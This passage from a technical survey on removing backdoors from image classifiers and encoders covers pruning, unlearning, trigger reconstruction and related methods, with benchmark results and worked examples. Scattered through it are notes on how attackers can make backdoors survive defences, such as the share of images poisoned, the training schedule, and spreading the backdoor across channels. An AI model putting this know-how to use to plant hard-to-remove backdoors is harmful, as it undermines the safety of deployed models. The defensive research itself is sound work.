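Fine-tuning continues training from weights the attacker chose. She might find weights that contain the backdoor but are already close to a minimum of the error on clean data, so that fine-tuning would barely change them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase the backdoor, since in the limit this amounts to training from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed. They also tested only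 convolutional networks with ReLU activations and make no claim about recurrent networks, which process language and other sequences.

Later tests suggest that an attacker can get some of this protection by choosing how many training images to poison, without searching for special weights. *BackdoorBench* compares CIFAR10 networks with between 0.1% and 10% of their training images poisoned. After fine-tuning or fine-pruning, attack success first rose with the share of images poisoned and then fell sharply.

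The benchmark paper also looks more closely at fine-tuning against an attack that poisons images without changing their labels. With 5% poison, the network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations little. With 10% poison, it classified only 92% correctly, and its activations changed much more. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for the pattern, since a network that already fits the clean data has little left to learn from it. An attacker can leave the network in that state by poisoning fewer images.

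### Other ways to choose the neurons

Fine-pruning assumes that a channel serves either the ordinary task or the backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, checked this on ResNet-18 networks with backdoors from six attacks. They set one filter at a time to zero and measured two changes in the network's error $L$:

$$\text{clean loss change} = L_{\text{clean}}(\text{filter removed}) - L_{\text{clean}}$$

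$$\text{backdoor loss change} = L_{\text{trigger}}(\text{filter removed}) - L_{\text{trigger}}$$

$L_{\text{trigger}}$ is the error on triggered images when the attacker's label counts as correct, so a filter that helps the backdoor has a positive backdoor loss change. For some filters, both loss changes were positive, so removing them harmed both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Fine-pruning has trouble with these hybrid filters because they can be active on clean images. They then rank high and survive pruning, and only fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor in them.

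Calculating the change in backdoor loss requires the trigger, which defenders do not have. Later pruning methods therefore rely on signs of a backdoor that they can detect from clean images or from the weights alone.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang published in 2021, disturbs neurons' weights in whatever way most increases the error on clean images, then prunes the neurons most sensitive to the disturbance. A sensitive neuron can be active on clean images, so a pruning-aware attacker can't protect the backdoor just by moving it to active neurons. ANP relies on information from batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations during training, so it does not carry over directly to networks without them.

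Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), from 2023, first makes the network unlearn clean images by training it to get them wrong. It then tries to restore clean accuracy by adjusting only a mask, which holds one scaling factor for each filter's output. Filters that aren't needed to restore accuracy end up with low mask values, and the defender prunes them.

Li and colleagues use the size of a filter's weights instead. Networks usually train with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't reduce the error, so a filter's size reflects what it contributes to both the ordinary task and the backdoor. In their networks, most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters that mattered equally to clean accuracy. A large filter that contributes little to clean accuracy may therefore be part of the backdoor. By contrast, engineers who prune a network to make it smaller usually remove the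 filters with the smallest weights.

The method turns this into an optimisation problem. Each filter $j$ with weights $w_j$ gets a mask $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the defender looks for the masks that minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m) + \lambda \sum_j m_j \|w_j\|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As an illustration, take two filters that matter equally to clean accuracy, one with norm 5 and one with norm 1. Switching off the larger one reduces the penalty by $5\lambda$ and the smaller one by only $\lambda$, so the larger one goes first.

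Li and colleagues found this penalty sufficient against BadNets and WaNet's warping trigger, but some newer attacks leave smaller backdoor filters. Against those attacks, they first train the network to do worse on clean images while shrinking its weights. This shrinks clean filters faster than backdoor filters, which makes the backdoor filters stand out. They also identify the filters that clean accuracy depends on and protect them from pruning. They report that their method outperforms RNP against more than ten kinds of attack on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. The method assumes that the attacker trained with weight decay or something like it, which a defender who downloads a network cannot check directly.

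Channel Lipschitz pruning also works from the weights and needs no data at all.

### Results on newer attacks

The 2018 experiments used three triggers, and the benchmarks now include many more. Xu and colleagues, who compared how much defences reduced accuracy on poisoned and never-poisoned networks, also recorded whether each defence removed the backdoor. They counted a run as a success if the attack success rate ended at 5% or less and the network remained usable. They ran each attack with 5 to 11 random seeds, again on CIFAR10 classifiers with 10% poisoned training data.

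| Attack | Trigger | Fine-pruning removed it in at least half the runs | Accuracy lost to ANP, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Yes | 6.50 |
| SIG | Faint signal over the whole image | Yes | 5.30 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Yes | 5.15 |
| Blended | Second image blended in faintly | No | 7.03 |
| LF | Low-frequency pattern | No | 6.78 |
| FTrojanNN | Pattern in the frequency components | No | 6.84 |
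| Refool | Reflection, as in a window | No | 6.33 |
| Trojan | Patch optimised for the network | No | 7.29 |
| BPP | Reduced range of colours | No | 6.42 |

Fine-pruning removed the BadNets backdoor with all eleven seeds, but it almost always failed against Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. Xu and colleagues applied three methods to 23 networks with these four backdoors: fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, which adds guidance from a second network to fine-tuning. Only one of the 69 runs succeeded, so fine-pruning repaired at most one of the 23 networks.

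A defender checking accuracy on her validation set would not have noticed that the backdoor remained. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 0.97 points on the Blended networks, close to the 1.12-point drop on networks without a backdoor.

ANP looks much better at removing backdoors, since it cleared at least half the runs for each of the nine attacks. But it lowered accuracy by five to seven points, and the benchmark's version chooses how many neurons to prune by checking attack success on the test set. That check requires the real trigger, which no defender has. When the team chose the number without that information, ANP's accuracy loss on networks without a backdoor rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points in the BadNets comparison.

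Li and colleagues treat RNP as the best earlier method, but in Xu and colleagues' runs it lowered accuracy by 35 to 79 points on the BadNets, Blended, LF, FTrojanNN, Refool and Trojan attacks. It also met the standard for removal in fewer than half the runs for each attack. Different settings may explain why the results disagree. *BackdoorBench* found that the pruning settings of ANP and two similar methods strongly affect both attack success and clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can use only clean accuracy to choose them.

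Even the success against BadNets depends on how the attacker trained the network. When Xu and colleagues trained BadNets networks with the usual reduction in learning rate, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in all 33 runs. Without the reduction, the same defences succeeded in 15 of 33. An attacker controls the training schedule, so she could leave the reduction out to make the backdoor harder to remove, though this would lower clean accuracy by about two points.

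Pruning before fine-tuning can also make the defense less effective. On CIFAR100, fine-tuning alone removed the BPP backdoor from all five networks trained with the usual schedule, while fine-pruning removed it from none. For WaNet, fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from three of five networks, and fine-pruning again removed it from none. These results contradict the 2018 paper, which presents fine-pruning as the defender's best choice in every case.

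Object detectors, which find and classify the objects in a picture, have proved harder still. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests fine-pruning on them with 5% of the clean data. Afterward, the median attack success rate was 94.7% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 74.7% on MTSD, a set of traffic signs. Pruning more heavily did not help. It lowered the success rate of some attacks, but only because the detector was failing in general. Attacks that use the trigger to make an object disappear from the output succeeded more often as pruning increased, presumably because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

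## Fine-pruning an encoder

Fine-pruning a classifier uses labelled images from one task to find idle channels, decide when to stop pruning and retrain the remaining network. Someone repairing an encoder may have plenty of images but no labels, and rarely knows every task that clients will build on it. They can still record activations to find idle channels, since this requires only images, but they need other ways to choose the images, decide when to stop pruning and retrain the network.

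### Idle on which images?

Suppose the four-channel layer from the classifier example is the last layer of an encoder, and each channel's average activation on an image is one entry in that image's feature vector. ResNet encoders compute their feature vectors this way, and a ResNet-18 has 512 such channels. The table adds a second dataset, again with invented numbers.

| Channel | Photos | House-number digits | Photos with the trigger |
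|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Channels A and B both appear inactive on photos, and removing them has almost no effect there, but A is the most active channel on digits. Suppose the encoder gives a "3" the vector (1.60, 0.01, 0.30, 0.50) and an "8" the vector (0.20, 0.01, 0.30, 0.50). Removing A and B turns both vectors into (0, 0, 0.30, 0.50), so no head can distinguish the two digits.

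Recording activations on both datasets helps, but the defender should keep the averages separate. If photos outnumber digits nine to one, A's pooled average is 0.1 · 0.90 = 0.09, so A still looks nearly idle. If she takes each channel's highest average over the separate datasets, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.02, so she prunes only B. But more varied images can also protect the backdoor. If B responds to white road markings as well as to a white-square trigger, adding street scenes would make B look active.

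### Stopping and retraining without labels

With a classifier, the defender stops pruning when validation accuracy falls too far. With an encoder, she could compare the feature vectors before and after pruning. If $h$ is the original encoder and $h'$ the pruned one, their average similarity on $n$ clean images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(h(x_i),\,h'(x_i)\big)$$

After she removes A and B, the similarity is almost 1 for the average photo but 0.34 for the "3", so the measure reveals the damage only if her images include digits. It can also be too strict, because a client who retrains her head doesn't need the encoder to produce the same vectors as before. In *Mudjacking*, Liu and colleagues use this similarity as a training objective, to keep their repair from changing the encoder's output on clean images. The defender could also use it to decide when to stop pruning, but their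 experiments don't test this. She could also train heads for a few labelled tasks and watch their accuracy, which would protect those tasks but not necessarily others.

The defender can retrain the encoder without labels by using contrastive learning, if she knows roughly how the provider trained it. SimCLR, a common contrastive method, places an extra trainable layer between the feature vector and the loss. If the provider published the encoder without that layer, the defender has to train a new one.

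The defender also needs images that the attacker hasn't poisoned. BadEncoder doesn't alter the pre-training data, so further training on that data is safe. If the backdoor came from poisoned pre-training data, as with CorruptEncoder, further training on it could reintroduce the backdoor.

Filtering the data first may not be enough to prevent a backdoor. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues poisoned 1% of the pre-training images with CTRL, an attack whose trigger strengthens certain frequencies in a picture. One of their baselines used clustering to find and discard suspicious images, then retrained the encoder on the rest. Across three contrastive methods and three datasets, attack success rates still ranged from 37.1% to 74.7%, compared with 49.1% to 99.0% without a defence.

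### Why the last layer may be the wrong place to look

The original method prunes the last convolutional layer. In an encoder, that layer is an unlikely place for a dormant backdoor channel, because of what the attacker trains the encoder to do. BadEncoder makes triggered images resemble a reference picture $r$ from the target class, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(h(x_i\oplus t),\,h(r)\big)$$

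Suppose the reference is a truck with the vector (0, 0, 0.80, 0.60). The triggered photo in the table has the vector (0, 2.10, 0.80, 0.60), which differs from the truck's only in channel B. Their similarity is 0.43, and it would be 1 if B were zero. Training to increase their similarity therefore lowers B's activation.

An attacker who controlled the head could train it to output "truck" whenever B is high, but one who backdoors only the encoder has to make the trigger activate the same channels that real trucks do.

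This argument doesn't rule out a dormant channel in an earlier layer, since later layers could turn its signal into the truck pattern. It also doesn't cover a last-layer channel that responds only to trucks, which the defender might prune because its average activation over a varied dataset is low. Pruning it could weaken the backdoor, but it would also make real trucks harder to recognise.

### A test on a small image encoder

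Liu and colleagues adapted fine-pruning as a baseline for their own repair method, using the same backdoored encoder and STL10 task as for the head-only repairs. They pruned 50% of the channels that were dormant on the reference input, the correctly classified image that the client had sent with the misclassified one. They then fine-tuned the encoder for 50 epochs, or passes over its pre-training data.

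The paper describes a dormant channel as one with a negative average activation. Since ReLU never outputs a negative number, this only makes sense for activations measured before ReLU. The paper doesn't specify the pruned layers or the fine-tuning loss.

| | Before | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.46% | 71.92% |
| Attack success rate | 99.82% | 6.65% |
| Triggered accuracy | 0.10% | 61.97% |
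| Triggered images in another wrong class | 0.08% | 31.38% |

Fine-pruning removed most of the backdoor's effect. The remaining attack success rate is roughly twice the 3.1% expected if the repaired model's ordinary errors were spread evenly across the wrong classes. Accuracy is still ten points lower on inputs with the trigger than on clean inputs.

Fine-pruning had slightly higher triggered accuracy than the best head-only repair, which used the exact trigger (61.97% against 58.91%), but its clean accuracy was more than four points lower. It did much better than the four other encoder baselines, which focused on the one reported pair of images and left attack success rates of 34.57% to 55.90%. Mudjacking beat fine-pruning on all three measures.

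The image the client reported was still misclassified after fine-pruning. This isn't surprising, because neither pruning nor fine-tuning uses that image, and 38% of triggered images still got a wrong label.

The test probably understates what fine-pruning can do. The original method averages activations over a validation set, but this version used a single image, even though the provider in the experiment had 50,000 clean ones. If that image showed a bird, many of the inactive channels would be ones that respond to trucks or ships. Pruning them could explain both the loss of accuracy and part of the drop in attack success, since the trigger works by imitating trucks.

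It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed. Fifty epochs of training on clean images might have weakened the backdoor without it, and the comparison doesn't include a run with only that training. The result covers one attack, one small network and one pruning share, and it comes from a team that had little reason to tune a method competing with its own. The pre-training images were also free of poison, which a real defender may not be able to assume.

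### Pruning from the weights alone

Channel Lipschitz pruning avoids the question of which images to use, because it needs none. Zheng, Tang and colleagues published it for classifiers in 2022. It scores each channel by how strongly its output can react to a change in its input. If channel $k$ outputs $a_k(z)$ when the layer receives input $z$, then for any two inputs

$$\|a_k(z_1)-a_k(z_2)\| \le \sigma_k\,\|z_1-z_2\|$$

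The defender calculates the score $\sigma_k$ from the channel's weights. A trigger is usually a small change to the image with a large effect on the output, so the method assumes that the backdoor's channels have high scores. In each layer, it removes the channels whose score exceeds

$$\mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's scores, and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses. Suppose channels A to D score 1.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.88. With $u = 1$ the limit is 2.38, so B goes. With $u = 2$ it is 3.26, and the backdoor channel stays.

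Zhang and colleagues tried this on encoders backdoored by BadEncoder and by DRUPE, an attack designed to keep the feature vectors of triggered images from standing out among ordinary ones. They applied it only to the encoder, which they knew was the poisoned part, and varied $u$ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. No setting gave both a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy, and the two fell almost together as they pruned more.

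To find out why, the team compared the scores with what the trigger actually does to each channel. For an image $x$, they measured

$$\|a_k(x)-a_k(x\oplus t)\|$$

where $a_k(x)$ is now channel $k$'s output when the network processes $x$. A defender can't calculate this because she doesn't have the trigger. In a ResNet-18 classifier trained on BadNets data, channels with higher scores tended to change more when the trigger was present. In a ResNet-18 encoder with a DRUPE backdoor, the scores were no reliable guide to the channels that changed.

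Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder's backdoor is spread over more channels. That is possible because small changes add up. Shifting 400 channels by 0.1 each moves a feature vector a distance of $\sqrt{400 \cdot 0.1^2} = 2$, the same as shifting one channel by 2. When the shift is spread over 400 channels, no single channel stands out, and a defender would have to remove a large part of the layer to undo it.

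The evidence for this is thin because the plot of scores against actual changes covers only one DRUPE encoder. The classifier also learned its backdoor while training from scratch, whereas DRUPE altered an already trained encoder. The difference in results may therefore come from how the attacker planted the backdoor and not from encoders as such.

Results from Zhu and colleagues fit that explanation. In a second baseline, they combined filtering and retraining with data-free pruning, presumably the Lipschitz method, which they call promising. Adding pruning lowered attack success in all nine settings, to between 13.1% and 35.3%. On CIFAR10 with SimCLR, it fell from 47.4% to 13.1%. Clean accuracy also fell, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. CTRL's backdoor forms during pre-training, as the BadNets backdoor does in a classifier, so it may leave clearer traces in the weights than DRUPE's does.

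However, Zhu and colleagues didn't test pruning by itself, and they used a different trigger. An attack that works 13% of the time is still a problem. Their own method reduced attack success to 5.3% or less, but it works during training, so it doesn't help someone who receives an already trained encoder.

### Choosing which channels to keep

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't rely on guesses about what a backdoor channel looks like. Their own defence, T-Core, looks for channels that are useful for a clean task and treats the rest as suspect. Like reconstructive neuron pruning, it first damages the network and then checks which channels help to restore it:

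1. Train a head on the encoder with the client's labelled images.
2. Make the classifier worse on those images by changing only the encoder's normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift each channel. Stop when training accuracy is below 20%.
3. Give every channel a mask between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Adjust only the masks, to restore accuracy on images believed to be clean.
4. Return to the original encoder weights and mark the 10% of channels with the lowest masks in each layer as untrusted.

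The normalisation parameters and the masks each make up less than 1% of the encoder's parameters, so the procedure can run on modest hardware. On CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18, it took 106 seconds and about 3.5 gigabytes of GPU memory.

The team either removed the untrusted channels and trained a new head, or reset those channels to random weights and trained them together with the head. In this test, the defender had clean labelled data for the client's task and used 20% of it for the filter. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate. The BadEncoder and DRUPE encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR10.

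| Attack | Task | No defence | Channels removed | Channels reset and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | STL10 | 76.58% / 98.51% | 64.46% / 0.01% | 76.26% / 0.90% |
| BadEncoder | Traffic signs | 80.77% / 99.63% | 63.70% / 1.12% | 90.07% / 0.43% |
| DRUPE | STL10 | 71.85% / 97.72% | 68.38% / 1.89% | 72.06% / 2.04% |
| DRUPE | Traffic signs | 76.39% / 98.10% | 63.49% / 2.26% | 90.81% / 0.02% |
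| CTRL | CIFAR10 | 75.31% / 44.90% | 50.83% / 2.54% | 62.42% / 0.74% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet, ten classes | 82.35% / 58.46% | 63.59% / 2.61% | 84.53% / 0.36% |

Removing the channels left an attack success rate of at most 5.23% across all 17 combinations of attack, encoder and task. But it also lowered clean accuracy by a median of about 12 points and by as much as 24, so the channels had contributed to performance on clean inputs too.

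The 0.01% in the first row is far below the 4% or so that the pruned classifier's ordinary mistakes would produce. Pruning may have made the classifier less likely to predict "truck" for any image, or the trigger may now push images towards a different class. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Resetting and retraining the channels looks much better, with attack success below 4% in every case and clean accuracy higher than without a defence in 13 of the 17. The gains should be measured against a fairer baseline, such as a clean encoder with the same training, because the undefended classifier has a frozen encoder while the repaired one can adapt a tenth of its encoder's channels to the task. That extra training probably explains why accuracy on traffic signs rose by 9 to 14 points. The published results for BadEncoder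 and DRUPE on house-number digits also look like a copying error, since both show 92.20% clean accuracy and 2.82% attack success after retraining.

Zhang and colleagues compared the filter with distillation, which trains a new encoder to copy the old one's feature vectors on clean images. Distillation often lowered attack success to a few per cent, but it can also copy the backdoor. On the digit task, with a DRUPE encoder pre-trained on CIFAR10, the attack still succeeded in 50.08% or 57.69% of cases after distillation, depending on which images were used. With the filter and no retraining of the encoder, it succeeded in 5.23%.

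A channel that outputs exactly zero on every image gets no gradient in step 3, so it keeps its mask of 1 and counts as trusted. The filter would thus tend to miss a perfectly dormant backdoor channel, the kind that fine-pruning catches most easily. Since the filter still stopped the attacks, the backdoors probably depended at least partly on channels that clean images also activate. The general damage from losing a tenth of every layer may also have helped stop them. Removing a random tenth of each layer instead would help separate the two effects.

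The filter ranks channels by their value for a single labelled task. That suits a client building one classifier, but a provider who removed the same channels for everyone could hurt performance on other clients' tasks, as in the example with digits.

The client also needs to know which of her images are clean. If she doesn't know, the full version of T-Core tries to select clean images itself, which can lower clean accuracy when the dataset is small. On STL10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the full version reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 4.29%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.58% to 55.23%. On traffic signs, with about 39,000 images to select from, clean accuracy rose to 90.86%.

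### Transformers

Many newer image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with attention layers and fully connected layers. The usual test for dormancy works poorly on them because they typically use the GELU activation function, which turns −1 into about −0.16 and 1 into about 0.84. A channel that outputs −0.16 on 84% of images and 0.84 on the other 16% has an average of almost zero, yet it separates the two groups perfectly. Averaging absolute values would give 0.27 and show that the channel is in use. But with GELU, even a channel that contributes little rarely outputs exactly zero, so the defender has no natural cut-off.

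T-Core's masks don't depend on dormancy, so Zhang and colleagues could adapt them. They treated each output of a fully connected layer as a channel, so a layer with 1,536 outputs has 1,536 masks. In the step that damages the network, they changed the parameters of layer normalisation, which transformers use in place of batch normalisation.

On a vision transformer with a BadEncoder backdoor, T-Core lowered attack success from 98.79% to 0.26% and clean accuracy from 60.33% to 56.46%. With a DRUPE backdoor, attack success fell from 99.83% to 4.50% and clean accuracy from 66.22% to 64.95%. These figures are for all of T-Core, including selecting clean images and retraining untrusted channels, so they don't show what the filter alone achieves on a transformer. Zhang and colleagues leave language encoders and zero-shot models such as CLIP to future work.

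## Unlearning a backdoor in an image classifier

Unlearning starts from triggered images, whereas fine-pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender collects a set of triggered images, called the forget set, and trains the network until it stops assigning them the target class. The hardest part is obtaining the forget set, because she doesn't know the trigger at first. She can reconstruct the trigger from the network, pick poisoned images out of the training data, or search for a new trigger at every step of unlearning.

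### Raising the error or teaching the right label

There are two ways to train on a triggered image. Gradient ascent keeps the attacker's label and changes the weights to increase the error on that label. Relabelling gives the image its correct label and trains the network as usual.

Suppose a small network separates stop signs from speed-limit signs, and the attacker's target is "speed limit". Channel S in its last layer responds to speed-limit signs and channel T responds to the attacker's sticker. The network computes a score $s$ and a probability $p$ for "speed limit":

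$$s = 4a_T + 6a_S - 3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

| Image | $a_T$ | $a_S$ | Score | Probability of "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Speed-limit sign | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Stop sign with sticker | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.98 |

The sticker also activates S a little, so the backdoor and the ordinary task share a channel. The error on the stickered sign with the attacker's label is $L = -\ln p$. One step of gradient ascent changes each weight $v_j$ by

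$$\Delta v_j = +\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = -\eta\,(1-p)\,a_j$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 5, the weight of T falls from 4 to 3.91 and the weight of S from 6 to 5.96. The score of the stickered sign drops only from 4 to 3.89, because $1-p$ is tiny while the network is confident.

The steps get larger as the backdoor weakens. After eleven steps, the stickered sign has a score of −0.71 and the ordinary speed-limit sign 1.12, so the network labels both correctly. The twelfth step lowers the scores to −4.89 and −0.56, and the network now labels ordinary speed-limit signs as stop signs. The method has no rule for stopping at eleven steps, and the error $-\ln p$ has no upper limit, so the weights can always move further.

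Relabelling minimises $-\ln(1-p)$ and changes each weight by $-\eta\,p\,a_j$. The first step lowers the stickered sign's logit from 4 to −2.14. The speed-limit sign's logit is 0.54 after this step, so that sign is still classified correctly. Later steps are smaller because $p$ is now small.

Even under relabelling, training on the stickered sign alone would eventually harm the network's recognition of ordinary speed-limit signs, so defenders add clean images. Suppose each step also includes one ordinary speed-limit sign, and the network gives its correct label probability $p_g$. The clean image pulls the weight of S back up with strength $1-p_g$. Under gradient ascent, the downward pull eventually approaches 0.5, and the two balance at $p_g = 0.5$, where the network is guessing. Under relabelling, the downward pull fades to almost nothing, so the clean image's upward pull dominates.

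With more than two classes, gradient ascent also trains the network not to classify a triggered dog photo as "truck", but doesn't train it to classify the photo as "dog" rather than "cat". Relabelling the photo as "dog" does both, if the defender knows the correct label.

Gradient ascent also overshoots on large models. In tests on CLIP, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that gradient ascent could remove even a backdoor built to resist defences, but the result depended heavily on when training stopped, and the model often lost substantial clean accuracy.

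### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is based on the idea that a backdoor gives the network a shortcut to the target class. Making an ordinary network classify every picture as a truck requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if "truck" is the target of a backdoor.

For every class $c$, the defender searches for a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern goes, and a pattern $\Delta$, which determines what it looks like. She minimises

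$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\,c\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the whole classifier, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\|m\|_1$ adds up the mask's values. The first term rewards patterns that send all clean images to class $c$, and the second keeps the mask small.

The defender then compares mask sizes across classes. Suppose the median is 75 pixels, a typical class deviates from it by 8, and the mask for "truck" has 9 pixels. The anomaly score is the distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the typical deviation, which gives 66/11.86, or about 5.6. This is well above the usual limit of 2, so she treats "truck" as the target class. To repair the network, she adds the recovered pattern to some of her clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network briefly on the mixture.

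BAERASER, which Liu and co-authors presented at the INFOCOM conference in 2022, also begins by recovering the trigger, but then uses gradient ascent. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes its first step as a generative search for trigger patterns. The second step reverses the attacker's training by raising the error on pairs of trigger and target label. An L1 penalty limits how far the weights can move. In simplified form, the defender minimises

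$$-L\big(f_\theta(x\oplus \hat t),\,c\big) + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j-\theta_j^{0}|$$

where $\hat t$ is the recovered trigger and $\theta^0$ holds the weights before the repair. A weight moves only if the pull on it exceeds $\lambda$, so most weights stay where they were.

The strength of the penalty is hard to set. In the road-sign example, gradient ascent pulls on the shared channel's weight with a strength of at most 0.5, so a penalty of $\lambda = 0.6$ would protect it completely. But the pull on the sticker's weight starts at 0.018, so the same penalty would also prevent the unlearning. According to the survey, BAERASER uses a dynamic penalty, which reduces the sharp loss of accuracy that gradient ascent otherwise causes.

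Both methods depend on the quality of the recovered trigger, and Neural Cleanse also depends on finding an unusual class. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR10 networks with 20% of the training images poisoned. When the trigger was a small white square, Neural Cleanse lowered attack success from 98.28% to 8.76%, about the 10% expected from guessing. When the trigger was a second image blended over the whole picture, attack success was still 33.96% afterward.

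Neural Cleanse did worst when the attack had no single target. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the classifier assign every image to the next class in the list, so no class stands out. The repair reduced attack success only from 85.02% to 82.88%. With seven triggers aimed at seven of the ten classes, the method detected no triggers.

Neural Cleanse can also report a backdoor where there is none. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it flagged 16 of 50 networks without a working backdoor. In the BadNets comparison, false alarms lowered the affected networks' accuracy by an average of 2.71 points. When networks did have the BadNets backdoor, Neural Cleanse removed it in eight of eleven runs.

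### Isolating poisoned images during training

Someone who trains a network on untrusted data already has triggered images, mixed in with the rest. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) finds them by how quickly the network learns them, since a white square that always comes with the label "truck" is easier to learn than what trucks look like. The paper tested nine attacks on CIFAR10, and in every case the error on poisoned images fell much faster than the error on clean ones. For six of the attacks, it was almost zero after two passes over the data.

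The method runs for 100 epochs and uses two different losses:

1. For the first 20 epochs, the defender trains with the loss $\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell$, where $\ell$ is the error on an image and $\gamma$ is 0.5. An image with an error of 0.9 gets ordinary training, while one with an error of 0.2 gets gradient ascent, which pushes its error back up.
2. She then takes the 1% of images with the lowest errors as the forget set $D_b$ and calls the rest $D_c$.
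3. For the remaining 80 epochs, she minimises the average error on $D_c$ minus the average error on $D_b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}[\ell(f(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

The first loss keeps the error on clean images near 0.5. The network learns poisoned images so fast that their error still falls below 0.5, which makes them easier to identify.

Deleting the suspicious images would not be enough. If an attacker poisons 5,000 of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, a forget set of 500 leaves at least 4,500 poisoned images in $D_c$, and some attacks need only 50 or 100. But the poisoned images all share one trigger and one target class, so gradient ascent on a few hundred of them can break the link between trigger and class for the rest.

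The main experiment used up to ten attacks on three datasets. The figures are averages over the attacks, and the last column gives the accuracy of an undefended network trained on clean data.

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 97.73% | 7.69% | 83.55% | 84.76% | 89.12% |
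| German traffic signs | 99.38% | 7.27% | 96.80% | 95.25% | 97.87% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.63% | 6.00% | 85.53% | 86.87% | 89.93% |

Li and his co-authors describe the accuracy as close to that of a network trained on clean data, though on CIFAR10 it is more than four points lower. Triggers that cover the whole picture were harder to remove. A blended-image trigger still worked in 16.23% of cases on CIFAR10 and 24.59% on traffic signs, perhaps because clean pictures can contain similar patterns.

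Unlearning with the 1% forget set reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack to about 5%, even when 70% of the training images were poisoned. Three other attacks ended with success rates between 16% and 27% when half the images were poisoned, but two of them stayed above 60% when 70% were poisoned. A larger forget set removes more of the backdoor but also includes more clean images, which lowers accuracy.

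The defender can't directly relabel the isolated images, because they carry the attacker's label and the true one is unknown. Li and colleagues tried substitutes on a BadNets network. Attack success was 30.23% after shuffling the labels of the isolated images and 11.21% after discarding those images and retraining from scratch, compared with 3.04% after gradient ascent. The substitutes used a forget set of 20% of the data, because most failed with 1%. At least half of the images in that larger set must have been clean, so shuffling gave many clean images wrong labels.

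Selecting a fixed share of the training data can harm the network when that data contains no poison, a problem that the experiments on poisoned data don't show. The 1% with the lowest errors are then the easiest clean images, and the method trains the network to get them wrong. Li and colleagues report a loss of only 0.71 points on clean CIFAR10 data. In Xu and colleagues' runs, however, the method ruined 41 of 50 networks without a working backdoor. In the BadNets comparison, it lost 33.2 points on those networks and about 9.4 on the poisoned ones.

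The two teams used different networks and software, which may explain the gap. But the method also ruined Zhang and colleagues' traffic-sign classifier at one setting.

### Searching for a trigger at every step

Neural Cleanse recovers a trigger once and then trains against it. Zeng and his co-authors' method, I-BAU, repeats the search throughout the repair. It needs a small set of clean, labelled images and solves

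$$\min_\theta \;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner problem is to find one pattern $\delta$ that does the most damage when added to every clean image, with $C$ limiting its strength. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the network still labels the altered images correctly. Gradient ascent changes only the pattern, while ordinary training on the correct labels updates the weights.

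The search maximises the error on the correct labels, so the defender doesn't need to guess the target class or how many target classes there are. Adversarial training, a common defence against small malicious changes to an image, has the same form but finds a separate change for each image, whereas a backdoor trigger has to work on all of them.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate, finding a pattern and then training against it as if it were fixed. When Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a BadNets network, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and the runs differed widely. Changing the weights also changes which pattern is worst, and plain alternation ignores this. I-BAU takes it into account. If $H$ is the average error above and $\delta(\theta)$ the pattern that the search found, the gradient for the weights is

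$$\nabla_\theta H + \big(\nabla_\theta\,\delta(\theta)\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

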